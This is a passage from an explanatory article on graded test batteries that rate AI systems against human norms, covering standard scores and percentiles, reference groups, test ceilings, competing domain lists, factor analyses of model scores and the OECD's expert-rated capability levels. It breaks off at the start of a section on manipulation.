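# Graded test batteries that rate AI systems against human levels in emotional, reasoning and physical tasks

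## What a graded test battery is and how a score becomes a rating

A graded test battery for artificial intelligence is a set of tests, grouped by area of ability, that rates an AI system on a scale from far below the human average to far above it. The method comes from psychologists, who have given people batteries of this kind since the early twentieth century, mostly to measure intelligence. A modern clinical report on one adult can include twenty test results and about as many summary scores. AI researchers use the same scoring method, but they give the questions to a machine and compare its results with people's results on the same questions.

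For decades the best-known comparison of machines with people was a single pass-or-fail test. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed an imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and tries to tell the machine from the human. The result depends heavily on the judge. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that returned canned replies to key words, convinced some users that it was psychoanalysing them. At a Royal Society meeting in October 2025, covered in Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, the computer scientist Wendy Hall said Turing had overestimated people, "because it's incredibly easy to fool people". Sarah Dillon of Cambridge argued there that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some human intellectual operations. Machines now do pass. Cameron Jones, who ran a controlled version of the game with recent language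 models, says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that it is "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans". A pass-or-fail result doesn't show whether a system is better at arithmetic than at comforting people, or whether this year's version improved at either. Separate tests with graded scores can at least address those questions.

### The parts of a battery

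The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education defines a *battery* as "a set of tests usually administered as a unit". The scores are usually scaled so that they can be compared between tests. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used IQ test for adults, is an example. Its fifth edition, the WAIS-5, covers five *domains*, or broad areas of ability: verbal comprehension, visual spatial ability, fluid reasoning (roughly, solving unfamiliar problems), working memory and processing speed. Each domain has several *sub-tests*. In Block Design, a visual spatial sub-test, the examinee arranges coloured cubes to match a pattern.

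The *WAIS-5 Score Report* (2024), a specimen from the test's publisher, Pearson, gives a sample examinee aged 70 an overall score of 111, where 100 is average. She scored 124 for verbal comprehension and 97 for working memory, a 27-point gap that the overall score doesn't show. The list of separate domain ratings is her *profile*. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same layout for AI systems, with a rating for each of ten cognitive faculties, such as memory and social cognition. Each rating gives the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms. The case for a profile is probably stronger for machines than for people, because a machine can perform extremely well in one domain and very badly in another.

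The *reference group* is the set of people whose results define what "average" and "far beyond" mean. The 70-year-old's report shows that she earned 31 points on Block Design. On a scale where 10 is average, that score rates an 11 against people her own age and an 8 against people aged 20 to 34. Whether she is slightly above or slightly below average therefore depends on the reference group.

Both of those ratings are *norm-referenced*, meaning they place a score among the scores of a reference group, as in "recalls more than 90% of adults do". A *criterion-referenced* rating describes which specified tasks the test taker can do, regardless of how others perform, as in "can recall a list of seven two-digit numbers". A criterion-referenced test usually needs a cut score as well. For example, if the criterion is adding single-digit numbers, the tester has to decide whether 80% correct counts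 as being able to do it.

Criterion-referenced ratings have the advantage of telling a reader what the system does. Their weakness is that they don't compare across domains, since nobody knows how many remembered numbers equal a given level of skill at, say, judging one's own certainty. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to get both at once. They grade each task by the demands it makes, using written descriptions of the levels, and then pin the levels to the proportion *p* of the world's population that would succeed:

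L = −log_B(p)

With the base B set to 10, a task that one person in ten can do sits at level 1 and a task that one in a thousand can do sits at level 3. (Estimating *p* for all of humanity from the few groups who have actually sat the tests is the hard part.)

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. The construct is the concept behind the test, and often it can't be measured directly. A newsletter from the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) uses sadness as an example. To measure it, a tester collects indicators such as hours slept, the emotions people report, and perhaps body weight, since both overeating and undereating are associated with sadness. But people also gain weight for other reasons. Similarly, an empathy test made of long written stories may measure reading ability as much as empathy.

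Test developers look for this kind of slippage by comparing tests with one another. A new test of verbal intelligence should correlate highly with established tests of verbal intelligence and less highly with tests of language development. If it doesn't, it may be measuring language development instead. Pearson's *Standardized Clinical Assessment for Practitioners* (2023) warns clinicians against asking for "the validity coefficient" of a test, because validity is a collection of evidence for one particular use. Testing AI systems adds the problem of contamination, because if the test items were in a system's training data, a high score may reflect memory of the answers.

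A *ceiling* is the highest result a test can register. A spelling test of twenty common words has a low ceiling, so a decent speller and a professional lexicographer will both score twenty.

### From raw score to rating

A raw score, often just the number of correct answers, means little by itself. Pearson gives the example of a second-grader who scores 32 when children his age average 40. How low that score is depends on how much the children's scores vary, which is usually measured by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean. If the standard deviation is 4 points, his score is two standard deviations below the mean, which is very low. If it is 10 points, his score is less than one standard deviation below, which is little cause for concern.

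The z-score expresses this distance as a number:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the test taker's score, m is the mean of the reference group and s is the group's standard deviation. The boy's z-score is −2 in the first case and −0.8 in the second. Publishers of intelligence tests commonly convert this to a standard score, which spares everyone the decimals and most of the minus signs:

standard score = 100 + 15z

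An average performance is then 100, and the boy gets either 70 or 88.

If people's scores follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, the z-score also determines the percentile rank, which is the percentage of people who score lower. Some publishers also count people with the same score, which makes little difference unless many people tie. A z-score of −1 is the 16th percentile, 0 is the 50th, 1 is the 84th and 2 is the 98th. If scores cluster at one end of the scale, these figures no longer hold, and the tester has to find the percentile rank by counting the people who scored lower.

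Words come last. The fourth edition of the Wechsler adult scale, published in 2008, divides the standard scores into seven bands:

| Standard score | Label | z-score | Share of people under a normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 and above | Very superior | 2 and above | about 2% |
| 120–129 | Superior | 1.33 to 2 | about 7% |
| 110–119 | High average | 0.67 to 1.33 | about 16% |
| 90–109 | Average | −0.67 to 0.67 | about 50% |
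| 80–89 | Low average | −1.33 to −0.67 | about 16% |
| 70–79 | Borderline | −2 to −1.33 | about 7% |
| 69 and below | Extremely low | below −2 | about 2% |

Both the cut-offs and the labels are conventions. A score of 124 is "superior" in the fourth edition, "very high" in the fifth, and "above average" in the scheme of the *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology consensus conference statement on uniform labeling* (2020). The statement proposed uniform labels because a score of 75 could be "borderline", "low" or "poor" depending on who had published the test. The conference considered widening "average" to one standard deviation either side of the mean, which would have covered about 68% of people, but chose a narrower band that covers about half. So a claim that an AI system performs at "the human average" is vague until someone states the band.

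### Three systems and two reference groups

Suppose people in general average 60 on an invented test marked out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and three AI systems score 35, 62 and 95. The first system's z-score is (35 − 60) / 10 = −2.5, and the other two have z-scores of 0.2 and 3.5. Under a normal curve, the three systems fall at about the 0.6th, 58th and 99.98th percentiles. Wechsler's terms for these levels are extremely low, average and very superior. The three results span most of the range a graded battery is meant to cover.

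The same three scores, from the same systems on the same test, can also be compared with those of a group of specialists, who average 85 with a standard deviation of 5.

| System's score | Reference group | z-score | Standard score | Percentile | Wechsler label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | People in general | −2.5 | 62.5 | 0.6th | Extremely low |
| 62 | People in general | 0.2 | 103 | 58th | Average |
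| 95 | People in general | 3.5 | 152.5 | 99.98th | Very superior |
| 35 | Specialists | −10 | −50 | effectively 0 | Extremely low |
| 62 | Specialists | −4.6 | 31 | about 0.0002th | Extremely low |
| 95 | Specialists | 2 | 130 | 98th | Very superior |

The system that scored 95 drops from one in about 4,300 people to one in about 44 specialists, which is still very good, but is the level of the best person in a large department. The "average" system, which scored 62, falls far below the specialist average, partly because the specialists' mean is higher and partly because their scores vary less. If their standard deviation had been 10, like everyone else's, a 62 would have been at about the 1st percentile, which is poor but imaginable. The standard score of −50 follows from the formula, but it is mostly a sign that the specialists are the wrong group for describing that system.

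A person's percentile also depends on the comparison group. Williams, Flanders and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of fitness for duty of underperforming physicians*, pooled two samples of doctors who had taken a computerised screening battery. The battery's general norm has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, while the doctors averaged about 109, with a standard deviation of about 11. A doctor who scores 90 is therefore at the 25th percentile of the general norm, which is average, but at about the 4th percentile of doctors. Williams and colleagues were concerned that general norms would let doctors with real cognitive problems pass the screening. Both percentiles are correct, but readers need to know which group each refers to, so the neuropsychologists' statement recommends that clinicians name the group every time.

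These numbers may also be less precise than they look. Suppose the middle system's score varies between runs, so that its true level could be anywhere from 56 to 68. Compared with people in general, that range runs from the 34th percentile to the 79th, because so many people score near the middle that a few points move a system past many of them. Near the top, the same number of points changes the percentile much less. Going from 85 to 95 is as large a gain in points as going from 62 to 72, but it moves a system only from the 99.4th percentile to the 99.98th, so the improvement is easy to miss.

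The 99.98 figure also comes more from the curve than from observation. If one person in 4,300 scores above 95, a sample of a thousand people will most likely contain nobody who does. Burnell and colleagues treat the 99th percentile across all ten faculties as a sign that a system matches almost anyone in the sample. They ask for further scrutiny before anyone concludes more, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. Beating the best person in the sample would be a somewhat stronger test, but the uncertainty around a maximum score is hard to quantify.

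### What the ceiling does to "far beyond human"

The highest possible score on the invented test is 100. Compared with people in general, that score gives z = (100 − 60) / 10 = 4, a standard score of 160, which about one person in 32,000 would reach. Compared with the specialists, it gives z = 3, a standard score of 145, which about one in 740 would reach. These are the highest ratings the test can give. A system that barely managed the hardest question and one that could easily have answered questions ten times harder would both get 100, so "far beyond human" on this test can only mean that a system answered every question correctly.

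On tests with low ceilings, the top label can mislead. The American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology consensus panel cites Judgment of Line Orientation, a 30-item test of judging the angles of lines. In its reference group, 28% of people scored 29 or 30. The test's manual nonetheless puts those scores at the 86th percentile and calls them "superior". The panel recommends that clinicians write "within normal expectations" instead. A perfect score on such a test shows that an AI system lacks a deficit, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the system is superhuman.

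The usual remedy is a harder test. Sixteen-year-olds can take either Wechsler's adult scale or the children's one. Pearson's *Test framework, revision goals, and general practice issues* advises clinicians to consider the adult scale for those of high ability, because it has a higher ceiling, and recommends the children's scale for those who may be below average, because it has a lower floor. Builders of AI tests do much the same once the leading systems all score near the ceiling, which is called saturation.

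Harder questions raise this limit but don't remove it, because a scale based on human performance can't extend past the best human. Under a normal curve, the best of the roughly eight billion people alive would have a z-score of about 6.3, or a standard score of about 195. On the logarithmic scale of Romero and colleagues, with base 10, a task that exactly one living person could do would sit just below level 10, and a task that nobody can do has no finite level. One can still compute a standard score of 300, but there is no one at that level to compare the system with, and some psychometricians doubt that standard scores do more than rank people even in the ordinary range. Above the best human, the rating has to be criterion-referenced, meaning that it describes the tasks the system completed.

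## How the domains are chosen

Designers usually choose which abilities a battery should cover by adapting an existing list from psychologists. Google DeepMind, the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries) and a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety have each recently drawn up a list for AI systems. All three lists include reasoning, but they differ a lot on emotion, bodily skill, speed and creativity.

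### How test scores become a list of abilities

The most influential list of human mental abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory starts from the observation that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

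Factor analysis tries to explain a large table of such correlations with a few unobserved quantities, called factors. The simplest version has one factor:

score on test i = λᵢ × g + eᵢ

Here g is a person's standing on a factor that all the tests share, λᵢ (the "loading") is how strongly test i depends on it, and eᵢ is everything specific to that test, including luck. When all variables are standardised, two tests that share only g should correlate at the product of their loadings. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and a general-knowledge test has a loading of 0.7, the predicted correlation is 0.56. If the real correlation is 0.75, the tests share something else, and the analyst adds a factor common to only the verbal tests. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, so g explains 64% of the variance in vocabulary scores. Across a varied set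 of tests, the largest factor in human samples explains 40 to 50% of the variance.

Decades of this work produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, *broad abilities* such as fluid reasoning in the middle and *narrow abilities* such as induction at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises a version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew that has 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. The broad ones include short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed, but also touch, smell and psychomotor ability. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), nearly all major IQ tests have adopted the approach over the past three decades. The five domains of the Wechsler adult scale are a small selection of the broad abilities.

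Factor analysis gives the theory a much better empirical basis than a committee's brainstorm would, but it can only find abilities that existing tests sample. None of McGrew's 16 abilities is emotional, which may reflect what psychologists chose to test as much as how minds work.

### Three lists for AI systems

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) follows the theory most closely, and McGrew is a co-author. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten domains carry equal weight. Three concern memory (working memory, and the storage and retrieval of long-term memories), two concern the senses (visual and auditory processing), and the rest are speed, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, general knowledge, and reading and writing. It leaves out motor skill and touch to measure the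 mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind also drew on brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models. Eight of their ten faculties are meant as building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that need several of the eight at once. The list also includes text perception, which has no direct human equivalent because people read through their eyes or fingers, whereas a language model receives text directly.

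*Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) uses nine human abilities as its domains. Two of them concern robots (manipulation and robotic intelligence). The other seven are vision, language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition together with critical thinking, and a joint domain for knowledge, learning and memory. The OECD wanted the indicators to help governments think about work and education. It chose abilities over job tasks, which economists often use to study automation, because a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of tasks and most need several abilities at once. Another argument for using human abilities is that they barely change from year to year, so the framework should stay usable as AI systems improve.

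| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues (DeepMind) | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | No domain. Inferring mental states is under reasoning; recognising facial expressions is under visual processing | Mainly social cognition; emotional tone of voice is under generation | Social interaction |
| Reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning, with mathematics separate | Reasoning, but solving novel problems is under problem solving | Problem solving; critical thinking shares an indicator with metacognition |
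| Bodily skill | Left out, except for moving a pointer | Motor control, one entry under generation | Manipulation; robotic intelligence |
| Speed | A full domain | Measured across the faculties, but not itself a faculty | No indicator |
| Creativity | No domain; producing ideas quickly is under memory retrieval | No faculty; related abilities are under executive functions, memory and problem solving | A full indicator |
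| Other omissions | Smell | Detailed treatment of touch and smell; tendencies such as risk-taking | Abilities beyond the human range, which a later version may add |

Some of these differences follow from the purpose of each list. A ministry that wants to know what will happen to warehouse jobs, for example, has to include manual tasks. Other differences reflect judgements about what counts as an ability. DeepMind excludes speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. It excludes creativity because quality is subjective and varies by field, and because novelty plus quality may just describe intelligent behaviour in general. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, list ten narrow abilities under speed, from reading speed to reaction time.

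The same domain name can also cover different abilities in different batteries. Hendrycks and colleagues treat working memory as a separate domain, while DeepMind counts it as an executive function. The same system could get a lower "reasoning" rating from one battery than from the other, so readers need to check which abilities each rating covers.

The choice of domains also affects any overall score. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a scale that starts from the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability:

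G = 0.5 × (average of four cognitive domains) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

A system that scores 90% in each cognitive domain and 10% in the sensorimotor one gets 50% overall. It would get 74% if all five domains had equal weight, and 90% if the sensorimotor domain were excluded. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism of Hendrycks and colleagues' approach. The theory determines the domains, but the designers still choose the weights, the rule for combining scores, and how to adapt human tests to machines. This is a good reason to report the profile of domain scores, although the profile still omits anything the designers didn't include.

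### The cognitive decathlon and the I-athlon

Test batteries for machines predate the current interest in AGI, and one early design gave the body a large role. In the mid-2000s DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a programme on biologically inspired cognitive architectures, meaning software modelled on the human mind and brain. The psychologist Shane Mueller and colleagues proposed a "cognitive decathlon" in 2007 to test the results. It was designed for an embodied agent, and its tasks came largely from experimental psychology, covering vision, search, memory, motor control, and learning words for objects and actions. People who think human intelligence grew out of moving around and handling things will probably find this list more natural than one that excludes motor skill.

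Sam Adams, Guruduth Banavar and Murray Campbell of IBM used the same sporting analogy for their I-athlon (2016), a series of events intended to improve on the Turing test. They objected that Turing's game relies on deception and tests little besides language. They wanted to test several dimensions of intelligence, score the results objectively and largely automatically, and measure partial progress. Their proposal was mostly a method for designing events, so it is less tied to one theory of human ability than the decathlon or the list by Hendrycks and colleagues.

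### From a domain to a single item

A domain such as "executive functions" is too broad to test directly. The appendix to DeepMind's framework breaks it into six abilities, including cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks, concepts or ways of thinking. The appendix does not provide sub-tests or items for these abilities, so the test designer has to supply them.

One candidate is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which neuropsychologists have used for decades. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapted it for language models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. The test taker sees a card and must match it to one of four others by colour, shape or number, without knowing which rule applies. Suppose the card has three green stars, and the options are two blue stars, three red crosses, one green circle and four yellow squares. A system that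 picks the blue stars is sorting by shape. If the tester answers "wrong", the system should try another rule. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning.

A system earns 5/g for each rule, where g is the number of guesses it needed to get five in a row. Two wrong guesses followed by five right ones give 5/7, or about 0.71. The easy version has six rules in succession and a limit of 64 guesses, and the final score is the average over all six, with zero for any rule left unfinished. The full path is therefore:

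| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain | Executive functions |
| Ability | Cognitive flexibility |
| Sub-test | Wisconsin Card Sorting Test |
| Item | Match the card with three green stars, given the feedback so far |

Each of these steps leaves something out. Switching between sorting rules is only one kind of flexibility, and a person who is excellent at it may still be unable to drop a failing business plan. Haznitrama and colleagues compared ten models' scores on a hard text version with their scores on another benchmark of task switching. The correlation was only 0.24, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. They suggest that the other benchmark is less demanding because each item has only one switch. That may be right, but the result gives little support for treating either test as a measure of flexibility in general.

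The same sub-test could also raise a system's executive-function rating in one battery and its reasoning rating in another. Hendrycks and colleagues define a narrow ability called adaptation as inferring unstated classification rules from feedback. That is very close to a description of the card-sorting test, but they place adaptation under on-the-spot reasoning rather than executive function.

### Abilities that group together in people may not do so in machines

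The main objection to all of these lists is that they describe people. Vocabulary and general knowledge are grouped together because people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. The same may not be true of AI systems, which are built and trained differently. Researchers can check by running factor analyses on the scores of many language models, treating each model as one test-taker.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first attempt of this kind on a broad set of tasks. Burnell later led the DeepMind framework. The team found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. These explained 82% of the variance, but with only 29 models the statistical fit was poor. The groups were also not quite what a psychologist would expect, since two deductive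 reasoning tasks loaded only weakly on the reasoning factor and a task of spotting toxic comments loaded strongly on it.

Larger samples have mostly produced one dominant factor:

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | Three factors, explaining 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor explaining 66%, plus a weaker one for knowledge and reading |
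| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor explaining 75% |

Ilić and Gignac tested the human theory most directly. They chose 12 tests to represent four of its broad abilities: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. The average correlation between the tests was 0.73, well above the human figure, and the four-ability model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. The individual correlations help explain why. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, and a set of elementary mathematics problems were both supposed to measure fluid reasoning, but they correlated at only 0.45. HellaSwag correlated at 0.95 with Winogrande, which was supposed to measure reading and writing.

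Some of the difference from people comes from the testing itself. Machines don't get tired, so they can take tests with thousands of questions, and longer tests give more consistent scores and higher correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than in people. The battery was also narrow, with no spatial tests.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the general factor is mainly a stand-in for model size. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 sub-tests, mostly of reasoning and language, and the largest of five factors accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together. Similarly, if children aged 4 to 18 took a test battery, nearly all the scores would correlate, because older children are better at nearly everything. When Kearns built size into the analysis and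 allowed scores to rise with it along an S-shaped curve, three factors of more comparable weight (41%, 36% and 14%) replaced the dominant one.

Size seems to be only part of the explanation. In Kearns's data, it accounts for a bit under half of the variation in models' standing on the dominant factor. Controlling for size lowers the average correlation between sub-tests from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the level seen in people. The number of factors also depends on the method and the mix of tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), for example, breaks the broad dimensions of earlier studies into many finer skills. The studies don't agree on a replacement for the human list, but they give good reason to doubt that its groupings apply to AI models. Kearns concludes that researchers shouldn't expect the theory to transfer intact.

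One number may not be enough to describe AI systems, even when their scores show a strong general factor. Factor analysis describes how models differ from one another, and an ability that every model lacks produces no differences. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage, while GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics. If every model in a sample scored zero on storage, factor analysis could not detect the gap, however much it mattered to users.

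DeepMind answers the objection by saying that its list describes what a system can accomplish and makes no claim about how. This seems right, though incomplete. If a job needs planning, an employer wants to know whether the system can plan, regardless of what planning correlates with among language models.

A few sub-tests may not represent a whole domain. A psychologist who finds that someone can repeat nine digits has reason to expect good results on other short-term memory tests, because researchers have seen that pattern in many people. The same inference about machines needs separate evidence. DeepMind's protocol specifies several tasks per faculty in varied formats, which helps, but its designers acknowledge that they still need studies linking each faculty to real-world performance.

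Even equal scores can have different causes. Haznitrama and colleagues ran a spatial working-memory test in which test takers open boxes to find hidden tokens and try not to reopen empty ones. Eleven people averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so most of their errors came from forgetting. The models had the full record throughout, yet several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. In one condition, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description was added to the picture. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models struggle to use information they already have, though difficulty in reading the picture would produce much the same result. Under either explanation, it would be misleading to attribute the models' low scores to poor working memory.

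### What the laboratories' own benchmarks leave out

A list of domains also helps to find gaps in existing tests. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) collected the 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported when they released Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. They sorted the benchmarks with a published scheme that divides mental functions into three tiers. AI has largely mastered the first tier, which includes language comprehension, and has made partial progress on the second, which includes planning and logical reasoning. AI researchers have rarely explored the third, which includes emotional intelligence, empathy, cognitive flexibility, self-reflection, lifelong learning and touch.

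Almost all of the benchmarks reached only the middle tier. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles with unfamiliar rules require cognitive flexibility, and τ²-bench, whose customer support simulation requires some understanding of what the customer is thinking.

The finding is partly circular, since functions that researchers rarely explore are unlikely to have many benchmarks. Mineault and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-5.2, to sort the benchmarks, although they repeated the sorting 50 times to check that the results were stable. But they classed each benchmark by the highest tier it involved, which should, if anything, overstate testing of the neglected functions. DeepMind's review of existing benchmarks also found large gaps in some of the same areas (metacognition, learning and social cognition), as well as in attention.

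A factor analysis of those 37 benchmarks could not have found an emotional ability, because almost nothing in them measured one. A designer who starts from a list of domains at least knows which tests are missing. The OECD found no adequate formal tests for social interaction and creativity, so it asked experts to fill the gaps.

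## Ratings by expert panels using written levels

The OECD asked experts to describe five levels of ability in prose for each of nine domains, and then to judge which level AI had reached. The resulting AI Capability Indicators are criterion-referenced, but most of them have no fixed set of sub-tests. This lets the OECD rate abilities that have no good test, such as catching a waiter's eye in a restaurant. But the ratings depend on how the experts worded the levels and how they interpreted patchy evidence.

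### How the experts build a scale

According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the indicators over about five years. The OECD counts 32 authors for the technical chapters. Team sizes varied widely, with fourteen people credited with the social interaction scale, two with the problem-solving scale, and one, the robotics specialist Elena Messina, with the manipulation scale. A panel rating can therefore be mostly one person's reading of a field, checked by others.

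Each team identifies what makes tasks in its domain hard. For manipulation, this means the movements required, the objects, the surroundings, constraints such as time limits, and how well a robot copes when any of these change. The team then writes the five levels. Level 1 covers what AI systems mastered long ago, and level 5 covers everything people can do in the domain. The levels in between are supposed to differ in kind, not just by a few points on a test.

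The next step is to link the levels to evidence. Ideally, every level would have a formal test that both people and machines had taken, but many areas have no such test. Vision was one of the domains with more evidence. Its team sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and judged 32 component skills, using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT. For manipulation, Messina found 11 benchmark tasks at the lower levels and no benchmark that properly covered levels 4 or 5. The social interaction team had so few benchmarks that it mostly analysed well-known systems one at a time.

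Where there isn't enough evidence, the experts use their judgement. In late 2024, another 25 researchers reviewed the results, some looking at the whole framework and others at the scales in their own fields. The OECD released a beta version of the indicators in June 2025. The OECD technical report includes a draft scale for consciousness that is not in the beta version.

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* requires a system to "consistently and reliably" show most aspects of a level's description to be awarded that level. The experts put language models on the border between levels 2 and 3 for language because the models reasoned poorly, made things up and couldn't keep learning after training. The models still got a 3 because they met most of the other requirements for that level.

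The OECD methodology chapter has a stricter rule, under which AI at a given level can do *all* aspects of the ability up to that level. The two rules may be compatible, since the chapter also says that the scales describe the general state of the art and that any one system may lack some aspects. On that reading, the field as a whole must cover all aspects of a level, possibly with several different machines, while a single machine need only cover most of them. Someone who reads that AI is "at level 2" will probably imagine one system that can do everything in the description, but there may be no such system.

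### The ratings of November 2024

The published ratings describe the best systems of November 2024, so they are now a historical record.

| Domain | Level | Systems behind the rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models | Benchmarks for half of about 40 types of language task |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | Analysis of individual systems |
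| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planners and solvers | AI benchmarks, human tests and example systems |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program | Examples of what AI systems produced |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models | Three benchmarks, with an estimate of how much metacognition each question needs |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and other generative AI | Analysis of how the systems are designed |
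| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | 120 applications and 32 component skills |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | 11 benchmark tasks |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation | Literature, workshops and interviews |

These ratings don't all describe the same system. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, earned the 3 for creativity because it found strategies that surprised people. The OECD considered language models typical of level 2 for creativity.

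The team rated vision at level 3 because that was the highest level at which some systems performed robustly. Ratings are not averages across systems. Half of the 120 vision applications performed at level 2, and three reached level 4.

The experts' ratings also differ slightly between sources. The overview rates language models at level 2 for metacognition, while the OECD chapter with the full descriptions, written by the team that developed the scale, rates GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3". A one-point difference would be trivial on a 100-point test, but on a five-level scale it could move a rating from below the middle to the middle.

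### Three scales, level by level

The table below condenses the OECD descriptions for one emotional, one reasoning and one physical domain.

| Level | Social interaction | Problem solving | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detects that someone is there; gives scripted responses | Solves problems that arrive as equations, logical constraints or structured data | Moves cereal boxes from known positions into cases |
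| 2 | Recognises individuals; detects emotion from tone and context; recalls past events | Solves problems stated in a field's standard terms | Picks up toy blocks from a table and puts them in a container |
| 3 | Reads body language; infers intentions; takes turns at an intersection | Solves problems described in everyday language | Sets a table; handles delicate materials |
| 4 | Attracts a waiter's attention; notices that a student has stopped paying attention | Spots problems in a complex social setting and works out an approach | Unloads a dishwasher |
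| 5 | Fits into any social setting and adjusts in real time | Handles messy problems that cut across fields such as law and medicine | Helps a person get dressed |

#### Social interaction

The social interaction team used seven dimensions. Three describe the setting: whether the system has a body, remembers earlier encounters, and has a distinct identity. The other four are skills in communication, dealing with emotions, perceiving other people, and solving social problems.

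GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the robot dog AIBO both received a rating of level 2. GPT-4o had a strong social memory, but it had no body, perceived people poorly and, in the experts' view, had no sense of identity. AIBO has a body, a basic identity and basic perception, but it is much worse than GPT-4o at solving social problems. The shared rating doesn't show that GPT-4o is better suited to helping with a letter of condolence and AIBO to providing physical company.

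One problem with the scale is that it includes having a body. The OECD includes this because full human social interaction happens between embodied people over time, which is reasonable if the domain is meant to cover all of human social life. But it puts text-only systems at a disadvantage however well they comfort people, so the rating is a poor guide to how a chatbot would handle a conversation about grief.

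The team had good reason to use expert panels rather than rely on users' impressions, because people tend to believe AI systems are responding to them socially even when they aren't, as ELIZA's users did.

#### Problem solving

In an invented example of the problem-solving levels, a system at level 1 receives the equations for an object sliding down a slope and calculates its final speed. At level 2, it gets a textbook question about a 30 kg mass on a smooth slope of ten degrees and has to work out which equations apply. At level 3, someone asks how fast a child on a sledge will be going at the bottom of a hill, and the system has to decide that it can treat the child and the sledge as one sliding mass. At level 4, the system watches the children and notices, without being asked, that the run ends at a road. At level 5, it also gets the parents, the landowner and the council to agree on what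 to do about it.

At higher levels, the calculation barely changes, but the system has to put together more of the problem for itself, which is how a level-2 system can be superhuman. The OECD's examples are planners, satisfiability solvers and model checkers, which all manipulate explicit symbols. A planner receives a list of facts about the start (such as which parcel is in which depot), a list of facts that should hold at the end, and a set of permitted actions with their conditions and effects. It then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the end. A satisfiability solver looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. A model checker searches the possible states of a system, such as a chip design, for one that breaks a rule.

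No person can match these programs on large problems, so a norm-referenced rating on logistics planning would put the planner above every human. But the planner can't use an email from a customer who is moving house next week unless somebody first translates it into the planner's formal language. Even level 2 looks generous by the OECD's own wording, since the description of level 1 includes logical constraints, planning and scheduling.

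The OECD calls performance "quantitatively superhuman" when a system does something people can also do, but faster, more accurately or with more data.

Language models had roughly the opposite strengths. They accepted problems in everyday language, a level 3 ability, but the experts found them so brittle that *From PISA to AI*, a blog post from the OECD's team, rates them at level 1 overall. The experts thought this was still true of the preview of o1, an early "reasoning" model that OpenAI released in late 2024.

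#### Manipulation

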